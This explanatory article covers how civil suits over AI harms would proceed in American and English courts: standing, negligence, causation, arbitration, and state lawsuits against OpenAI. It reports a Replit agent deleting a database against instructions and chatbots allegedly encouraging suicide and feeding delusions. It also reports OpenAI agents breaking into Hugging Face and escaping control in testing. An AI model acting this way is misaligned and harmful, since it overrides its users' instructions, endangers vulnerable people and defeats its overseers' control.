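# How civil lawsuits would handle harms caused by AI: standing, proof of causation, damages and the strength of a case

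## How a civil suit for harm works

A civil suit is a court case in which one party asks a court to make another party pay for a harm or stop causing it. Most suits over injuries rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy, usually money. In the podcaster Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, gave examples ranging from car accidents and medical malpractice to punching someone in the face.

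American courts are now hearing the first major batch of tort suits over artificial intelligence, including cases from families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These cases follow the same procedure as other tort suits.

The person who sues, called the plaintiff (or "claimant" in English courts), needs nobody's permission to start. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a guide from the federal judiciary, the plaintiff files a complaint that describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. The plaintiff also pays a fee, which the court can waive for people who cannot afford it, and delivers a copy of the complaint to the defendant. None of this proves the claim. Athens-Clarke County's *Procedure in a Civil Case*, a guide for jurors in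 Georgia, tells them that the opening documents are not evidence and only state what each side contends. The claim is tested afterwards, in stages, and can fail at any of them.

### Tort suits and other proceedings

The same event can lead to several kinds of legal proceeding, which differ in who starts them, what that party must prove and what it gets if it wins.

| Proceeding | Who starts it | What they must prove | What the winner gets |
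|---|---|---|---|
| Tort suit | The injured person | A legal wrong that caused them harm, as more likely than not | Usually money, sometimes an order to stop the conduct |
| Contract claim | A party to the agreement | A binding promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss, as more likely than not | Usually money for the loss; punishment is rare |
| Prosecution | Almost always a public prosecutor | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | A conviction, then a sentence such as prison or a fine |
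| Regulator's action | A government agency | A breach of a statute or rule, often without any need to show an injury | A fine, or an order such as a product recall |

The distinction between tort and contract matters most when the injured person has no contract with whoever caused the harm. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes contracts as "the law of deals" and torts as "the law of duties." A pedestrian has no agreement with the driver who hits her or the company that built the car, but she can sue them because the general duty to take reasonable care does not come from a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

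### What the plaintiff has to prove

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the most general tort and the usual one after an accident. The outline in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Motorists owe one to pedestrians and to other drivers.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that duty, for instance by looking at a phone instead of the road.
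- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two was close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify easily; lost revenue on its own often does not.

A plaintiff who fails to prove any one of these elements loses the whole claim. A driver who texts through a red light and hits nobody has breached a duty but owes no damages, because nobody was harmed. A surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless operation also owes no damages, because the surgeon breached no duty. Under strict liability, which applies to some torts, a defendant can owe damages despite having taken every reasonable precaution, but the plaintiff must still show causation and harm.

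A plaintiff in a civil suit must prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the "preponderance of the evidence". This means showing that her claim is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence makes it 51% likely that the defendant's carelessness caused her injury, she has proved causation. If it is only 49% likely, she ordinarily gets nothing, rather than 49% of her loss. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, so a person can avoid conviction and still lose a civil suit over the same conduct.

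### Who decides, and who pays the lawyers

In an American jury trial the judge rules on the law and the jury finds the facts. Weil gave Filan the example of negligence, where the judge decides what duty the defendant owed and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. The judge also decides which evidence the jurors may hear. The jurors then decide whether the defendant is responsible and, if so, how much money the plaintiff should get. Federal civil juries have six to twelve members, who must be unanimous unless the parties accept less, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists. States set their own rules, and in California nine jurors out of twelve are enough. In England a judge sitting alone decides nearly every civil case, and juries are used mainly for claims of fraud, malicious prosecution and false imprisonment.

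The two countries also divide legal costs differently. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Injured people often pay their lawyers a share of what they recover, and no fee if they recover nothing. In England, the loser normally pays much of the winner's bill as well as their own. Personal injury claims are a major exception. Since 2013, a plaintiff who brings one honestly and loses has usually not had to pay the defendant's costs.

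### A suit over faulty brakes

On 29 August 2012 Solomon Mathenge, 74, was driving a used Infiniti QX56, a Nissan SUV, through Hollywood when the cars ahead of him stopped at a red light. By his account he pushed the brake pedal to the floor and the car kept going. He swerved into the oncoming lanes and hit a van, killing Saida Mendez and two of her daughters. The California Court of Appeal's ruling in *Hilario Cruz v. Solomon Mathenge* (2019) gives the history of the litigation.

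Seven weeks after the crash, the girls' father, Hilario Cruz, sued Mathenge, the obvious defendant. A police mechanic examined the car and found the brakes working, and in February 2013 the police arrested Mathenge on a charge of vehicular manslaughter.

In December 2014, Mathenge's daughter heard about a separate lawsuit in which Nissan drivers described the same thing happening to them. Mathenge's car came out of storage, and its computer held a fault code from a brake sensor. In 2015 the victims' relatives added Nissan and its brake supplier, Continental, as defendants, and Mathenge sued both companies himself. At this stage they had only a cautious allegation. In the *Consolidated Complaint* (2017), posted by Cory Watson, one of their law firms, the relatives alleged that the sensor's failure "may have caused" Mathenge to drive into the intersection.

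A defendant can answer a complaint or ask the judge to throw it out. Nissan tried to end Mathenge's claim early by arguing that he had missed California's two-year deadline for injury suits, but the judge refused. Discovery comes before trial and lets each side compel the other to produce documents and give testimony. Witnesses may also have to answer lawyers' questions under oath, and seven other Nissan owners testified this way about pedals that had gone to the floor. Continental paid to settle the claim against it before jury selection began.

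The trial opened in June 2017. Nissan had received 37,184 warranty claims over false codes from the sensor, and 4,527 of those customers had said that the pedal went to the floor. Nissan argued that Mathenge had stepped on the accelerator by mistake. Its expert estimated his speed at impact at 72 miles per hour, while the plaintiffs' expert estimated 47 or 48. The judge let the jury hear from the other owners, but only as evidence that Nissan knew about the complaints.

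After nearly four weeks, the jury found against Nissan. *Nissan Hit With $25M Verdict Over Brake Failure That Caused Fatal Collision* (Siegel, 2017) gives the vote as ten to two. The jurors decided that the brake design was defective, that Nissan had been negligent in not recalling the car, and that each of these failings was a substantial factor in the harm. They also found that Mathenge had been negligent, but put his share of the responsibility for the deaths at zero because his negligence had not been a substantial factor in the relatives' loss. Nissan argued on appeal that these findings about Mathenge were contradictory. The appeal judges disagreed, because he had been careless in not wearing a seat belt, but that could hurt only himself. His breach therefore had not caused the relatives' loss.

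The trial court entered judgment in August 2017. The awards totaled about $25 million, which the court later reduced by $3.3 million to reflect Continental's settlement. Nissan lost its appeal in February 2019, more than six years after Cruz filed suit.

The criminal case against Mathenge had ended in January 2017 without a trial. The federal car-safety regulator had asked Nissan about the sensor years earlier and then dropped the matter. The relatives could still sue, and they won. The verdict awarded them money but did not require Nissan to recall any vehicles, and NBC Los Angeles' *Nissan Ordered to Pay $25 Million Nearly 5 Years After Deadly Crash* (2017) noted that the vehicles in question were still on the road.

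This course is unusual, because the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, according to U.S. Courts. Courts can also reduce or overturn a verdict. In another Californian brake case, a jury awarded a motorcyclist $161 million, the trial court cut the judgment to $41 million, and the Court of Appeal then reversed what was left, according to the winning lawyers' account in Horvitz & Levy's *Soulliere v. Suzuki* (2026).

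### Why the same rules reach AI

Cruz could sue without a statute about brake sensors because judges in common-law countries built most of tort law themselves, one case at a time, though legislatures sometimes change it. When a new kind of accident comes to court, judges reason from earlier cases. In 1916, when cars were still fairly new, New York's highest court ruled in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a man could sue Buick over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. The decision helped establish that manufacturers owe a duty of care to people who never dealt with them directly.

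Tort liability also applies to AI in principle, unless a statute removes it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls this kind of liability "ambient". According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing American law.

English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The law firm Freshfields summarises its central conclusion in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) as being that existing law can generally deal with harms from AI and that England needs no wholly new regime. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker points out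 in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The law applies, but the outcome of any given case is uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it remained to be seen how courts would define an AI developer's duty of care, or decide when a developer had breached it. Later that year the American Law Institute approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to work out principles from existing tort doctrine. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law carry weight in American courts.

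Four terms recur in these cases. An AI model is a mathematical function, fitted to large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use, such as a bank that runs its customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running software, without a person directing each step.

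The chain may include more companies than these. Filan asked Weil about a case in which one company trains a large general model, another adjusts it for a particular task and a third sells the result, which then hurts somebody. Weil thought the victim could potentially sue all three. The victim cannot sue the AI system itself, because it has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. The plaintiff has to identify people or companies to sue, and ordinarily has to prove the elements of the claim against each of them. A developer's poor testing, for example, does not by itself show that the deployer was careless.

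The companies often divide the risk among themselves by contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a developer that refuses liability for what a customer does with the model and requires the customer to take responsibility for testing it. Such a term can determine which firm finally bears a loss, but it does not ordinarily stop an injured person who never agreed to it from suing either firm in tort.

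## Who may bring a suit, and for what kinds of injury

In the United States, almost anyone can file a lawsuit against anyone else for almost any reason. Filing a complaint in federal court costs about $400, and the clerk who accepts it does not check whether the claim has merit.

A few rules restrain abuse. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a complaint or other court paper vouches that they have looked into the matter, that their legal arguments are not frivolous, and that they have evidence for their factual claims or will probably find it. Judges can penalise people who break the rule, but only as much as is needed to deter a repeat. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In California, someone who has lost five suits in seven years without a lawyer may need a judge's permission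 to file another, and English judges can impose similar restrictions. Every claim also has a deadline, such as the two-year limit that Nissan invoked against Mathenge in California. In England, plaintiffs have three years to sue over a personal injury, counted from the injury or from the day they could reasonably have known about it, whichever is later.

A sensible and punctual plaintiff can still fail, because courts do not accept every kind of injury as grounds for a suit.

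### Standing in the federal courts

The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have a personal stake in the outcome, a requirement called standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court set out the test that federal judges still use. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury of her own that has already happened or is imminent. She must be able to trace it to the defendant's conduct, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it.

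Standing is a formality in most tort suits. A plaintiff with a broken leg so clearly has it that the judge seldom mentions it. The test starts to matter when a plaintiff sues over an injury she fears but has not yet suffered, or over a rule violation that did her no harm.

In *Lujan*, an environmental group challenged a government rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a check for harm to endangered species. Two of its members swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where crocodiles, elephants and leopards were at risk, and that they meant to go back, but neither had set a date or bought a ticket. The Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not make the injury imminent.

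*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder for people who fear a future harm to sue. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers challenged a surveillance statute because they thought the government was probably listening to their calls with contacts abroad. Some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Court ruled five to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on a series of guesses: that the government would target those particular contacts, use this statute to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception and pick up the plaintiffs' own words. Their travel expenses did not give them standing either, because plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too speculative. The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes required only a "substantial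 risk", and later decisions have used that less demanding phrase, so the exact threshold is still unclear.

Two other cases are the closest to AI because they concern false information held by computer systems. Thomas Robins complained that Spokeo, a people-search website, falsely described him as a well-off married man with children and a graduate degree. A federal statute on consumer reports let him claim damages without proving any loss. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) the Court held that he still needed a concrete harm, which could be intangible, even though Congress had authorized the suit. The Court gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that would probably harm nobody.

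*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows where this line falls. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell to him because TransUnion, the credit bureau, had flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent the files of 1,853 of them to businesses. It had not sent out the other 6,332 files, at least during the months the case covered.

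The Court, again by five to four, ruled that the 1,853 had standing on their main claim, because their injury resembled defamation, but that the 6,332 did not. The majority compared the files of the 6,332 to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. The 6,332 argued that TransUnion might have sent out their files at any time. The Court answered that an imminent risk of harm can justify an order to prevent it, but does not by itself justify damages if the harm never occurs.

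Campaigners would also find it hard to establish standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe the drug, but said they would end up treating women who had complications from it. The Supreme Court unanimously found the link between the rules and any injury to the doctors too weak. It added that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money to oppose a policy, and that on some questions nobody has standing and people must turn to elected officials instead. A charity that sued a developer because it considered a model dangerous would have the same difficulty.

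### State courts and English courts

These limits bind only the federal courts. Some states have copied the federal test and others have not. California's constitution has no "cases and controversies" clause, and North Carolina's highest court ruled in 2021 that a plaintiff suing under a right created by statute need not show the kind of injury federal courts require. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, said the company's victory might be pyrrhic, because the 6,332 class members without federal standing could now try the state courts. If a defendant moves such a case to federal court and then disputes standing, the judge will usually send it back.

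Much of the litigation against AI companies is in state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, adding to a dozen earlier ones in California's state courts. Many of the earlier suits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding.

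English private law has no separate standing test, although standing does matter when somebody challenges a decision of a public body. The judge asks only whether the plaintiff has a cause of action, meaning a set of facts that entitles her to a remedy if she proves them. A landowner can therefore sue a trespasser who did no damage, because trespass, unlike negligence, does not require any.

In English law, the definition of each wrong limits which injuries count, and these limits can be just as strict. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd claimed compensation for more than four million iPhone users whose browsing he said Google had secretly tracked. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim because the statute compensated people for damage or distress, and Lloyd had not tried to prove either for any individual user.

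### Injuries that negligence law leaves out

A plaintiff may have standing to sue over an injury that the law does not compensate. Judges in both countries have limited the kinds of harm for which a careless defendant must pay.

**Exposure to a risk** is usually not enough to recover damages. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, breathed asbestos dust for an hour each working day for about three years in the tunnels around New York's Grand Central Terminal. He had no disease, but his experts put his added risk of dying from one at 1% to 5%. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to compensate him for his fear of cancer while he had no symptoms, or to give him a lump sum for future check-ups. The Court was applying a federal statute on railway workers, so states can be more generous. California, for example, allows people to recover the cost of medical monitoring that they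 can show they need. Britain's highest court likewise ruled in 2007 that workers whose lungs showed scarring from asbestos, but who felt no effects, had not suffered any damage.

**Purely financial loss** is the exclusion that matters most to businesses. American lawyers call this exclusion the economic loss rule. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on it, but nothing for four more batches it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court also denied recovery to businesses near a leaking gas field that lost customers as residents moved away. Judges worry that one careless act can cause financial loss to a practically unlimited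 number of people. They make exceptions, especially where the defendant took responsibility for giving the plaintiff sound advice.

Courts compensate **distress** readily when it accompanies a physical injury and much less readily when it occurs alone. In England, a plaintiff suing in negligence for distress alone must have a recognised psychiatric illness, so ordinary grief does not qualify. Someone traumatised by another person's injury can usually recover damages only if they are a close relative who saw it happen, and California applies a similar rule. American courts are more willing to compensate distress alone when the defendant behaved outrageously and caused it deliberately or recklessly.

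**Death** once ended the right to sue. In 1808 an English judge held that a civil court could not treat a person's death as an injury to somebody else, so a man whose wife had died after a coach accident recovered damages only for the month before her death. Parliament began to reverse this in 1846, and American states followed with similar statutes. Now the estate can pursue the claim that the dead person would have had, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. The statute lists which relatives can sue. In California these are mainly the spouse or registered partner and the children, with parents generally included only if there are no children. A fiancé has no claim. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025 both for themselves and as successors to their son's own claim.

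### Which harms from AI qualify

| Harm | Standing in a federal court | Ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| A death after chatbot use | Clear | Covers it, if the estate or the right relative sues |
| A wiped database | Clear, if the owner lost something by it | Doubtful, because the loss may be purely financial |
| A leaked personal file | Clear if somebody misused the data, disputed if not | Doubtful without financial loss or illness |
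| A biased rejection | Clear for the person rejected | Seldom covers it, but discrimination statutes do |
| A raised risk of catastrophe | Very unlikely | Does not cover it before the harm occurs |
| Harm spread thinly over a population | Depends on whether any one person can show an injury | Seldom worth claiming, or impossible to prove |

Families suing over a death have the least trouble here. One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived and say the chatbot drove them into psychosis. Because psychosis is an illness, they are not relying on distress alone. The hard question in all three cases will be what caused the harm.

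In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. He recovered the data. If he had not and had sued, a court would have had to decide whether lost data is damaged property or only lost money. England's Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that an electronic database is not a physical thing that somebody can possess, and American courts have disagreed with one another. An owner who cannot sue in negligence has to rely on the contract with the vendor, including any limits on liability the vendor wrote into it.

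A lawsuit over leaked files depends largely on whether anyone has seen them, as it did in *TransUnion*. In 2022 a federal appeals court let a woman sue her former employer after hackers posted stolen staff records on the dark web. Plaintiffs whose stolen data has not surfaced get mixed results. English judges have recently been more generous. In 2025 the Court of Appeal revived data-protection claims by more than 400 police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses, although most could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The officers still had to show that their fear of misuse was well founded.

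Someone turned down for a job by biased software mostly loses wages, which negligence law would treat as financial loss and usually not compensate. Statutes against discrimination give the applicant another way to sue. After more than 100 rejections, Derek Mobley used them to sue Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. In 2024 a federal judge let his main claims go ahead. Before suing, an applicant like him has to find out that software played a part in the decision.

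The law offers private plaintiffs the least help when AI has only raised their risk of harm. Suppose a new model increases the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. Someone who sued over this would face the same obstacle as Buckley, because she is not yet hurt, and the same one as the *Clapper* plaintiffs, because her injury depends on a series of events that may never happen. Even if a judge accepted the figures, everyone else would bear the same risk, and federal courts generally leave grievances shared by the whole public to elected officials.

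When harm is spread thinly over many people, each person's injury may be too small to justify a lawsuit or too small to prove. If bad advice from a chatbot costs ten million users $3 each, each user has a concrete injury but no reason to hire a lawyer, although a class action can combine their claims. If a chatbot slightly impairs its users' thinking, probably no single user could prove it.

### Arbitration clauses

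A plaintiff with an obvious injury may have agreed in advance not to go to court. Many companies' terms of service require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury and the loser has almost no right of appeal. A 1925 federal statute requires American courts to enforce such terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, and the Supreme Court let the company enforce an arbitration clause that also barred class actions. Hardly anyone would arbitrate individually over $30, so in practice such a clause can end a small claim.

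AI companies also use arbitration clauses. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included one, with 30 days to opt out. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, had tried to send her case to arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15, and to cap its liability at $100.

Plaintiffs can argue on several grounds that a company's terms do not bind them. Minors can usually cancel contracts. Some states, including California in most cases, treat a wrongful-death claim as the family's own, so the dead person's agreement does not bind the family. A bystander never accepted the terms. In England, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

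Arbitration clauses ordinarily do not bind the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's agreement to arbitrate disputes with his employer could not stop a federal agency from suing the employer over the same dispute, because the agency had not signed the agreement.

### Suits by state attorneys general

Each American state has an attorney general, its chief lawyer, who can sue without having been injured. Attorneys general usually sue under a state statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026), these statutes are attractive because the state often need not prove that any particular person suffered damage, it can often collect a penalty for every violation, and the cases are hard to move to federal court. Kentucky used this approach against Character.AI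 in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states could adapt it.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state brings ten counts "in the public interest" in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Four allege breaches of Florida's consumer-protection statute, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence. One of its examples is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says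 ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the chatbot helped the accused gunman operate his weapon and told him which parts of the campus were busiest. OpenAI responded by citing its protections for minors, such as age prediction and parental controls.

The other six counts rest on torts such as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and most look harder to win. To recover damages for negligence, Florida must still prove a breach, a causal link and a loss. It is suing over harm to "the State of Florida and its citizens", and the court may doubt that a state can collect damages for injuries to individual residents. The consumer-protection counts avoid that problem, at least for penalties and court orders.

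On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state's courts. The suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that dozens of private suits were already pending. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and feeds delusions, and that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Iowa's petition draws on private suits by bereaved parents,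 according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026), so a state can use a family's evidence without depending on the family's claim.

Some of the remedies these states want go well beyond compensation. Certain demands would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Before that, on 28 September, Florida asked its judge to pause the development of new models until more safety measures were in place, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026).

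California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, comes closest to treating increased risk as a wrong in itself. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. The state also cites possible attacks on power grids and hospitals, which have not happened. A private citizen with the same fear would almost certainly have no claim. California relies on its unfair-competition statute and on public nuisance, a tort that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. It seeks damages and an order to stop the risky activities. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied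 that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

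## The legal grounds for holding an AI company liable

A plaintiff with a recognised injury must also show a legal ground for holding the defendant liable. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model. A customer asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. The chatbot says yes, and he dies of internal bleeding after taking both. His widow could sue the pharmacy, the model's developer or both, on four main grounds.

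| Ground | What she must prove, besides causation and loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | Finding the careless act when nobody can explain the chatbot's answer |
| Products liability | The chatbot was defective | A chatbot may not count as a product |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon, and very dangerous even when done carefully | Courts keep this ground for activities such as blasting |
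| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a tort | A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot commit one |

Plaintiffs usually plead several grounds together, because winning on one is enough.

### Negligence

A company takes reasonable care if it does what a sensible company in its position would have done. The best-known attempt to make this standard precise is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case concerned the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, drifted into a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). Under the Hand formula, it is careless to omit a precaution when B < PL. If the precaution would only make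 the accident less likely, B has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 10 million questions a year, and one answer in a million seriously injures somebody, at an average loss of $500,000. That makes ten injuries and $5 million in losses a year. Automatically checking each answer against a database of drug interactions would cost $1 million and prevent eight of the injuries, or $4 million in losses, so a company that skips this check is negligent. Paying a pharmacist to read every answer as well would cost $20 million and prevent the last two injuries, or $1 million in losses. A company can skip the pharmacist without being negligent, so the two people who still get hurt each year have no negligence claim.

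Jurors rarely see the formula. Judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. English judges weigh the same considerations without using the formula.

These quantities are hard to estimate for AI. A model released last month has no accident record, and people will use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never thought of. Negligence law can also count the help that users lose, along with the price of a filter, as part of the burden of a precaution. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A model that refuses all such questions will not cause an overdose, but it will leave many people without an answer they needed.

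Defendants often point out that their competitors do the same as they do, which helps their case but does not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer that ran the same tests as its rivals could lose for the same reason. If it ran fewer tests or ignored its own published safety policy, the plaintiff can use that as evidence against it.

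Custom matters more in the professions, where a doctor who follows accepted practice has usually met the standard of care. Ramakrishnan notes that some scholars want a similar professional standard for AI developers, though it would require a body of accepted practice.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects negligence to be the usual ground for liability where no contract covers the harm. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2026). The Taskforce's July 2026 statement defines AI as autonomous technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks AI's unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user create legal uncertainty.

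The Taskforce thinks careless users of AI and careless developers of narrow-purpose applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. According to Freshfields' summary, the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable when the harm comes from a use that it could not foresee or that nobody tested properly. On that view, the widow has a better case against the pharmacy than against the developer. The Taskforce also thinks professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

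### Proving carelessness when nobody can explain the answer

A model's answers come from a vast array of numbers set during training, not from instructions a programmer wrote, so even the developer may be unable to explain why the chatbot approved the ibuprofen. This "black box" problem has persuaded some scholars that negligence law cannot work for AI.

The widow does not have to explain the numbers, however, because negligence concerns what the company did, including which tests it ran, what warnings it received and how it responded. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that this removes much of the black-box problem, since a court can judge whether the company acted reasonably without knowing how the system reached a decision. According to Ramakrishnan, for example, Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into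 one week so that it could launch a model a day before Google's rival product.

A plaintiff who cannot get evidence of this kind may be able to rely on the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court ruled for him because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and the warehouse owner was responsible for the barrel. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The plaintiff has to show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant was probably the negligent one.

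This rule is hard to apply to AI. Models sometimes give false answers no matter how carefully their developers test them, so one bad answer is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Also, the developer trained the model, the pharmacy set it up and the customer typed the question, and any of them could have made the mistake.

Ramakrishnan proposes to adapt the rule. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury with no other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

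- behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it
- behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety
- behaviour that departs from what the developer itself specifically intended

Ramakrishnan's clearest cases are a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself and one that assures a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him. By contrast, he doubts that any court would or should hold the developer liable without proof of fault if a lawyer truthfully told a chatbot that he was researching AI liability, discussed hypothetical suicides with it, and then used what he had learned to end his own life. He also distinguishes a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that offers a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. This distinction would probably favor the widow, because any pharmacist knows that combining ibuprofen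 with blood thinners is dangerous.

Some scholars would object that plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness uncover facts about corporate conduct that the public ought to know. Ramakrishnan replies that people with good claims shouldn't have to pay for a public investigation. He adds that plaintiffs have reason to look for this evidence anyway, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

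The doctrine is only a proposal, and it would leave many disputes over which failures are clear enough to qualify. It also would not help a plaintiff whose kind of loss negligence law excludes. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations and leaves her severely distressed. Existing negligence law would usually reject both claims, because the first loss is purely financial and the second is distress alone. He calls this a "remedial black hole", since a human who did the same things could be liable. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does what the criminal law or the law of intentional torts forbids people to do.

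### Products liability

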